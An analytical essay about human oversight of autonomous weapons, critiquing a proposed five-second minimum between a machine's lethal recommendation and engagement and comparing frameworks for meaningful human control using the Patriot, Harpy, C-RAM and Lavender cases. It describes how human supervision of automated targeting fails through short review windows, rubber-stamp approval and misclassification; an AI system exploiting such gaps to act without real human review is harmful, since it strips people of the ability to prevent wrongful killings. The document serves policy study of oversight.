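*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik for Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement it authorizes. She points out that the US directive on autonomous weapons sets no minimum time for human judgement, so an operator could satisfy it by glancing at a recommendation and approving it. Viteznik imagines a naval officer who has time to read a computer's 94% confidence rating for a target but not to ask about the other 6%.

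In a longer report from April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to put the minimum into law. Commanders could waive it when a mission required, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to Trophy, C-RAM and other systems that intercept incoming munitions. Commanders could require more than five seconds, for instance where many civilians were nearby.

The report also proposes requiring a person's approval by default, so the armed forces would have to justify removing that requirement. This is a larger change than the minimum delay, because an inattentive operator would then delay an attack instead of letting it go ahead. A law would need to require approval explicitly, because a minimum delay alone would also allow a machine to wait five seconds and then fire unless someone objected.

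The five-second minimum would also need to cover recommendations that arrive together. If a system proposes ten targets at once and all ten delays run at the same time, the operator has half a second for each. An operator with too many robots has the same problem. Requiring a separate five seconds of review for each target would solve it.

### Where the number comes from

The group supports the five-second minimum with three pieces of evidence. It concludes from research on drivers that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It bases its upper limit of ten seconds on experiments in telling friends from enemies in combat. It also cites the Tornado as a real case in which less than ten seconds was too short.

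The evidence about driving comes from Lu and colleagues' experiment with animated traffic scenes, which tested 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 and 20 seconds, but not 5. It offers little support for a steady gain between 3 and 7 seconds. On three of the four measures of accuracy (the number of cars, their positions and their speeds), people did only slightly better after 7 seconds than after 3, by about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Only their accuracy on the overall layout of the cars improved noticeably. Between 3 and 12 seconds, all four measures improved clearly, which would support a longer minimum.

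Another experiment, which Lu and colleagues summarize, is better evidence for five seconds. Few drivers who had 2 seconds to take over got through a hazardous situation safely, while those who had 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. But the experiment tested nothing between 2 and 5 seconds, so it doesn't establish five seconds as the minimum either.

A driver who looks up sees the actual road, and sees more of it by looking longer. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile, and looking at it for longer would not have shown them that the target was a Tornado until the computer reclassified it. Weapon operators may therefore need more time than drivers, because they have to get information from somewhere else. But an operator who has been following a ship for ten minutes may already know enough to judge a recommendation in two seconds.

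The combat evidence concerns a different kind of delay, in the information a soldier sees. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 volunteers each played a soldier in a computer simulation and tried to shoot only enemies. They could call up a map that showed where friendly soldiers were. When the map was 10 seconds out of date, they shot significantly more friendly soldiers, even if they knew about the delay. They still hit more than 90% of the enemies.

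The volunteers' information was 10 seconds old, but they did not have to wait 10 seconds before shooting. Old information is harmful however long a person has to think. In 10 seconds, a friendly soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 metres, enough to come out from behind a different building. Bryant and Smith call their choice of 10 seconds "somewhat arbitrary", and they tested no other delay, so their result doesn't show that a review longer than 10 seconds does harm. It suggests that the display should keep updating during a review, so that the operator doesn't approve an attack based on where things were when the machine made its recommendation.

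The most serious problem is in the Tornado evidence, where Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact but cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, which contains no such figure. The British inquiry's estimate of about one minute to decide is more reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

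The ten-second figure may come from a different measurement. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* cites a 2003 Army document for the statement that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto a computer's solution. This could be the veto period in automatic mode rather than the time the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

The case doesn't support the proposal whether the crew had a minute or, as the group believes, less than ten seconds. With a minute, the crew would have had twelve times the proposed minimum and still made the wrong decision. The group argues in its report that operators can't process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which would make five seconds too short as well. Viteznik accepts that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the Tornado, and says only that a minimum would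 make a solution possible.

### An exemption that depends on the machine

The proposed exemption for incoming munitions relies on the machine to recognize what it is shooting at, and Patriot failed to do this in both shootings. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where the F-18 was flying. Both would have counted as incoming munitions, so the five-second rule would not have applied to either shooting.

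Trophy is less of a problem, because it reacts only to small, fast objects very close to the vehicle. For a system that can also shoot down aircraft, it would be safer to base the exemption on the time available and exempt only threats about to hit. The five-second minimum would then have applied to the Tornado. The Patriot crew could have spent five seconds on a review and still had most of a minute left, even if the Tornado had been the missile they took it for. The minimum might have helped the F-18 even more. If the system had announced that it would fire in five seconds, the officer would have learned that his order had started an attack while he could still cancel it.

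### Speed, inattention and routine approval

Viteznik acknowledges that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed. But she says US forces already work with delays, for example when data reaches them late, and commanders could waive the rule.

The effect of the delay depends on the target. The attack boat in Viteznik's example might travel 125 metres in five seconds at 90 km/h, which would rarely matter to a ship that had been tracking it for several kilometres. If two tanks suddenly sight each other, however, a five-second delay could decide which survives. Commanders would probably waive the rule for such encounters, and if they waived it whenever speed mattered, it would apply mainly to attacks that people already had time to review. It would still be useful for those attacks if the armed forces planned to replace human review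 with automation.

Operators can also let the time pass without thinking. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that time is necessary but not sufficient, and also calls for training, better displays and a command culture in which operators are expected to question the machine. It wants developers to document where a system is likely to fail before the military buys it. The group is right that time is necessary, since no amount of training helps an operator who has half a second. But for Patriot in 2003, the other measures would have helped more than a five-second minimum.

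A report on the war in Gaza suggests that longer reviews can be superficial too. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that some of them had spent about 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum, on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a target. They said they used the time mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

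In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues set out to test whether people matching missiles to missions rely more on a computer when they are in a hurry. They expected this because the computer helps people cope with the extra work. If they were right, a minimum review time would reduce automation bias by removing some of the pressure. But the Patriot crews' trust in the system came from years of training and from its apparent success in 1991, and a few more seconds would not have undone that trust.

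Routine approval can also be a reasonable response to a machine that is usually right. If 94 of every 100 recommendations are correct, an operator who approves them all without looking will be right 94 times. An operator who checks each one will often find nothing wrong, and may gradually stop checking. The six mistakes may not become known until much later, if ever, so experience does little to correct the habit.

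Hawley recommends training with difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system and when to check it. Armed forces could also insert false recommendations into exercises and count how many operators reject after 5, 15 and 60 seconds. If operators rejected many more after 15 seconds than after 5, the five-second minimum would be too short. If they approved nearly all of them even after a minute, a longer delay would not help, and they would need better information or different training.

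## Ways of classifying control, applied to the cases

Patriot's crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, but Hawley considers the system fully automated in practice if the crew is poorly trained. Someone might accept his whole account of the shootings and still classify the crew's control differently. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have proposed several ways of classifying control, and these can give opposite answers for the same robot.

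### Time

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under meaningful human control, without agreeing on what that requires. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test with three factors:

- time: how long the weapon could still strike after people lose the ability to abort or divert it
- geography: how large an area it could strike in, and what is there
- discernment: how well it can tell targets apart, and how much it has to check before attacking.

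Lawyers would weigh the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two must do well on the rest. An anti-personnel mine does badly on time, because it can explode decades later, and on discernment, because a child or a goat can set it off. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would ban such mines except in places without civilians. The AMRAAM missile does well on all three factors because it flies for a few minutes at most, high above the ground and within about 100 km of the launching aircraft, towards one chosen target. Cook ranks a planned unmanned vessel, which could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact, between the mine and the missile. Regular check-ins with an operator would improve its rating.

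The test has no scale or weights, so two lawyers could score the vessel differently. Cook accepts that states would exploit this grey area, but points out that courts already use similar balancing tests. The ICRC (2022) also wants limits on duration and area, as well as effective supervision and timely deactivation. Under Cook's test, however, a weapon that nobody can deactivate may still pass if it is precise and confined to a small area.

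Cook's time factor measures the intervention gap but leaves out the intervention window, which was too short in Patriot's case. Patriot gets an excellent score on time because its crew could abort a missile in flight. In a note, Cook nevertheless treats Patriot as fully autonomous because it acts too fast for people to intervene in practice, which is a judgement about the window.

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), ask how far away in distance or time a person can be from an act and still control it. They say timely intervention could take anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, the possible harm and who is accountable. No person could intervene within picoseconds, but Roff and Moyes also allow another machine to intervene.

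Roff and Moyes limit how much one decision can cover. A person has to judge each attack, and a weapon may not move on to another without a new order. But nobody has settled how long a single attack can last or how far apart its targets can be, so a commander could call Harpy's entire search one attack and satisfy the rule with one decision. Roff and Moyes want to prevent the term from being stretched this way, and they regard the decision about where to set an attack's limits as political.

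Engineers have a rule that compares two lengths of time. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0*, model a machine that a person and an automatic controller operate together by radio. Each has a control loop, which consists of receiving sensor readings, working out a command and sending it. The form of control depends on how long the two loops take:

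| Human loop compared with machine loop | Form of control |
|---|---|
| Far longer | Supervisory control |
| About the same | Shared control |
| Shorter | Human-in-the-loop control |

The last row covers machines that are slower than people, though machines are usually faster. Some of the AI models that Zhan and colleagues tested on simulated robot arms took over a minute per decision, so a person working alongside one would have the shorter loop and do most of the reacting.

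The rule suggests that remote surgery is supervisory control, even though the surgeon commands every movement. If the surgeon sees the effect of a movement after 155 ms and the robot's motors correct their position every millisecond, the human loop is at least 155 times as long as the motors' loop. But the motors only hold the position that the surgeon has chosen. Comparing the loops makes sense only when either could be used to make the same decision.

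The ratio of the human's loop time to the machine's also leaves out harm. Suppose a rover's team sends commands once a day and its software picks a path every 10 seconds. The ratio is 8,640. If a gun's operator needs 10 seconds and its computer needs a millisecond, the ratio is 10,000. The ratios are similar, but the rover can usually stop and wait, while the gun may kill someone before its operator understands what is happening.

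### Causal role

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies people by what they contribute to a decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without them, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can prevent or change the result.

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a person goes from gate to switch between level 5 (approval) and level 6 (a limited time for a veto). The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, whereas Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind. They also distinguish three ways of being on the loop:

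- synchronous: the person can change a result before it takes effect
- asynchronous: the person reviews results afterwards and corrects the system's future behaviour
- anticipatory: the person sets limits in advance and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

Whether a role is synchronous depends on whether the person reviews a decision before it takes effect, not on the length of the delay. Someone who reviews a whole day's decisions before any of them takes effect has a synchronous role, even if the decisions wait for hours, but someone who sees a decision half a second after it has taken effect does not.

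One person can have several roles at once. In one example, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For emergency braking, the driver can have only an anticipatory role, such as adjusting the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

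Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee good judgement. Baum and Laux do not count someone who approves everything without thinking as an overseer, even if the machine cannot act without that approval. They also ask whether people can judge independently of the machine. The Patriot crew could barely do so, because it saw the Tornado mainly as a symbol that the computer had chosen.

### Which decisions the machine takes over

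McFarland's *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016) treats autonomy as a relation between an operator and a machine that can vary continuously, so there is no point at which a machine becomes autonomous. For a lawyer, it is more useful to ask which decisions the machine takes over and whether the law regulates them. "Decision" here means only that the computer starts an action as programmed, without a person's command.

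When a machine takes over a legally regulated decision, control and responsibility pass from the person who used to make it to those who developed and deployed the machine. In the Tornado case, the people who set the computer's criteria had largely determined what would count as a missile long before the crew saw anything. Rover programmers also influence how a rover gets around a rock, but the law of armed conflict does not govern that choice. Two machines can therefore operate for the same length of time without human intervention and raise very different legal questions.

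The transfer can leave people with legal duties they no longer have the practical means to fulfil. A commander must still avoid harming civilians, even though a programmer who has never heard of the town has determined what the weapon will recognize. McFarland later requires that people be able to intervene enough to meet their own duties, which limits how much control can be transferred away from them.

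### Limits set beforehand

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control a system even while nobody can stop it. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration but may mistake a bulldozer for one. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out with heavy machinery. It might still hit a bulldozer, but Wood compares this to throwing a grenade, which a soldier controls without controlling where each fragment goes. He requires users to understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do, and excludes weapons that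 keep learning after launch. He also expects more extensive precautions as the time between launch and impact grows.

Wood calls a system will-extending if it carries out what its user has decided, and will-offloading if the user leaves the decision to the system. A program that recommends targets can be will-offloading even if an analyst approves every strike. On this view, a careful crew controls Harpy even though nobody can recall it. But a Patriot crew that simply trusts the computer has little control, even though Patriot needs the crew's approval.

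The argument is convincing about what people could foresee, but less so about what they learn later. Wood imagines an office thermostat that he can set only in the early morning. A colleague who could fall ill in a cold room is coming that day, and he forgets to allow for this. He concludes that he controlled the thermostat and the mistake was his own, which seems right. But suppose he first learns of the visit when the colleague phones at noon. He has forgotten nothing, but he now wants a warmer room and can't have one because he can't change the morning's setting.

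A crew whose Harpy is still searching after a ceasefire is in the same position. Wood could reply that a careful crew would have chosen a shorter search in case of a ceasefire. That precaution is sensible because it shortens the intervention gap, so the length of the gap matters on his view too.

### Criticism of the loop vocabulary

Some critics want to stop talking about loops altogether. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives four reasons why the US Defense Department should stop.

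First, DiNapoli argues that whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on how one draws the loop, as it did for the AMRAAM pilot. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli also cites James Baker, who writes that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to use the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli also cites, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

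DiNapoli also objects that the vocabulary sets no standard for the quality of human involvement and draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made the crew's errors more likely. Finally, he dislikes describing people by their position relative to a machine, since the machine should be subordinate to them.

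DiNapoli proposes that control is meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares require that a person be able to intervene. His does not, so a weapon like Harpy could satisfy it.

He goes too far when he writes that it makes no difference to the loop concept whether the human is awake or asleep. A weapon that needs approval can't fire while its operator sleeps, but one that needs only the absence of a veto can. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" distinguish these two cases, though they don't describe how good the supervision is.

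Wilson and colleagues point out that "in the loop" in everyday use can mean either being kept informed or being able to send instructions. Someone copied into every email about a project is in the loop in the first sense but may have no influence on the project. Among other things, Wilson and colleagues would ask whether a machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction before it acts, a distinction that doesn't depend on the term "loop".

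### The six cases compared

Most of these tests come from debates about weapons. Many entries in the table therefore apply them outside their original subject. The time column gives the intervention gap, as in Cook's test, then the form of control under Pang and colleagues' rule. The other columns follow Baum and Laux, McFarland's 2016 article, Wood and DiNapoli.

| Case | Time | Causal role | Decisions the machine takes over | Control through limits set beforehand | Can people understand and shape the outcome? |
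|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | About a day; supervisory | In the loop for the plan, anticipatory during the drive | The path between waypoints | Strong | Yes, through the plan |
| Remote surgery | A fraction of a second; no comparable machine loop | In the loop for every movement | Filtering out tremor | Hardly needed | Yes |
| One operator, several robots | None, unless another robot can't wait; supervisory | In the loop for new instructions, on the loop in between | Routes around obstacles | Good if the operator knows how the robots behave alone | Less as the number of robots grows |
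| Harpy after launch | Hours; no human loop left | In the loop for the launch, out of it afterwards | Which radar to attack, and when | Strong if the crew chose the limits well | Only before launch |
| Uber's car in Tempe | None; supervisory | On the loop | Steering, speed and recognizing hazards | Mostly the company's, not the operator's | Only while the operator watches the road |
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode | None; supervisory | In the loop | Identifying the target | Weak, because the crew relied on the computer | They can shape it but may not understand it |

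The tests agree most about remote surgery, except that counting the motors' loop gives a strange result. They disagree most about Harpy and Patriot. Patriot ranks higher on a test of whether people can still intervene, while Harpy with a careful crew ranks higher on a test of whether people made an informed decision.

The rover goes longer between human interventions than Harpy, but few people would find it more worrying. Cook's other factors help explain this, because the rover moves through a small area with nobody in it. Cook designed the test for weapons, but the reasoning also applies to a machine that could do harm by accident.

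### Disagreements about facts, words and standards

To find out what kind of disagreement two people have, we can ask each of them what would happen at a particular moment if the supervisor pressed stop, and what would happen if the supervisor did nothing. If their answers differ, they disagree about a fact. Otherwise, they are using words differently or want different standards.

The disagreement over C-RAM is factual. According to the US Army, an operator certifies each target, but Peter W. Singer describes only a half-second veto. Engineers could settle this by launching a test target while nobody touches the console. If the gun fires, it did not need approval for that shot.

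Baker and Rasmussen seem to disagree only about words, since they include different parts of the same history in the loop. The two descriptions of the driver with cruise control differ in the same way. Specifying which decision is meant usually resolves such disagreements. For example, the driver chooses the speed setting, and the car determines when to brake to keep its distance.

The disagreement over the Patriot crew is partly about wording, since Hawley can accept that the crew was a necessary link and still call the system automated. But it is also factual, because his description implies that a poorly trained crew will rarely reject a wrong identification.

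Everyone agrees that no command can reach Harpy after launch. Wood counts the limits set before launch as control, whereas the ICRC also wants timely deactivation. Redefining "control" would not resolve this, because Wood and the ICRC would still disagree about which weapons to allow. Wood argues that requiring direct human control over individual attacks amounts to a ban in disguise, and would also rule out missile defences that few people object to. This is a good reason not to impose the same requirement on every weapon, but it does not justify exempting a weapon that searches for hours. A missile defence has only seconds to act, whereas Harpy's crew would have time to use a recall link if the weapon had one.

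Roff and Moyes disagree with Wood about what "attack" means and about how much should depend on one human judgement. If an attack is a single strike, their rule forbids Harpy to choose when and what to hit without a new human judgement. If an attack is everything that follows from one launch, the rule may allow the whole search. Agreeing on a definition would not settle the second disagreement.

### What follows from a blurred boundary

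Someone who doubts that direct control and supervision really differ could argue as follows. A team that commands a rover once a day is supervising it. Shortening the interval between commands by a second doesn't turn supervision into direct control, and neither does shortening it by another second. After enough of these steps, the team is steering with a joystick. If no step changed the kind of control, the team must have had the same kind all along.

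The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Such reasoning would also prove that day is no different from night. Many small changes can add up to a large one even if nobody can say which was decisive.

Numbers make this clearer. Suppose supervisors need 3 seconds on average to stop a robot, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and their times follow the lognormal curve used earlier for drivers:

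| Time available | Supervisors who respond in time |
|---|---|
| 1 s | Fewer than 0.1% |
| 2 s | 14% |
| 3 s | 56% |
| 4 s | 85% |
| 6 s | 99% |

Supervision almost always fails with 1 second and almost always works with 6. This is a large difference of degree, with no sharp threshold, since an extra tenth of a second never adds more than 5 percentage points to the success rate. A regulator can reasonably set a minimum of 5 or 6 seconds for this robot without showing that 4.9 seconds would be a different kind of control, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that driving slightly faster is a different kind of driving. Roff and Moyes are right that the exact line is a political choice, but 1 second is too short for anyone who wants supervision to work.

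The boundary is usually clear on any single occasion, because the stop command either takes effect before the collision or doesn't. It blurs when one label has to cover many supervisors and situations.

It also depends on what the person is trying to do. In Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, parking a car illustrates the range. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car every 100 to 500 ms. With automatic parking, the driver chooses the space and starts the manoeuvre, but can still intervene in several ways:

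- pause the car while a group of children passes, then let it continue
- take over the steering for a while
- make the car turn further away from a tree, for this manoeuvre only.

Pausing a robot takes the least understanding of any intervention, and usually the least time. A driver with three seconds may therefore be able to stop the car but not steer it safely. That driver is on the loop for stopping but, in practice, out of the loop for steering. The boundary between the two is clearer when we specify which intervention we mean than when we ask only whether the driver controls the car.

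### Approval and veto

If the person does nothing, an action that needs approval does not happen and one that is subject to a veto goes ahead, whether the person has half a second or an hour. The results of the two rules differ more as the time gets shorter. Suppose a machine makes 100 correct and 100 wrong recommendations, and its supervisor judges each one correctly if there is time. The supervisor's response times are those in the table above, and a recommendation lapses if nobody approves it in time.

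| Time available | If the machine needs approval | If the supervisor has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 1 correct action does not happen | 1 wrong action goes ahead |
| 3 s | 44 correct actions do not happen | 44 wrong actions go ahead |
| 2 s | 86 correct actions do not happen | 86 wrong actions go ahead |
| 1 s | Almost no correct actions happen | Almost all wrong actions go ahead |

With 6 seconds, a machine that needs approval and a machine subject to a veto produce almost the same results. With 1 second, the first does almost nothing, and the second does almost everything it recommends. Shortening the interval therefore makes a veto less distinguishable from no veto, but makes the choice between approval and veto more important.

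Requiring human approval before a machine acts isn't always safer, because an air defence battery that waits too long may be destroyed. Designers should choose the type of control based on what happens if nobody responds, and give the machine a safe way to wait where possible.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto can stop mattering in practice even when people have plenty of time. If a supervisor approves everything, all 100 wrong actions go ahead, just as they would if the supervisor never used a veto. Requiring approval still has some value when the supervisor falls asleep or an enemy jams the radio link, because the machine stops acting.

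A person can also approve more than they realize. The officer's order to ready Patriot's launchers led to the loss of the F-18. He was in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, although according to Hawley he did not mean to attack anything.

Someone may fully understand what they are approving and still approve too much at once, such as a Harpy launch that covers hours of searching. If the crew had to approve each attack on a radar instead, they would need a working link to the weapon and enough information to judge the target. Harpy would also have to break off its dive if no answer came.
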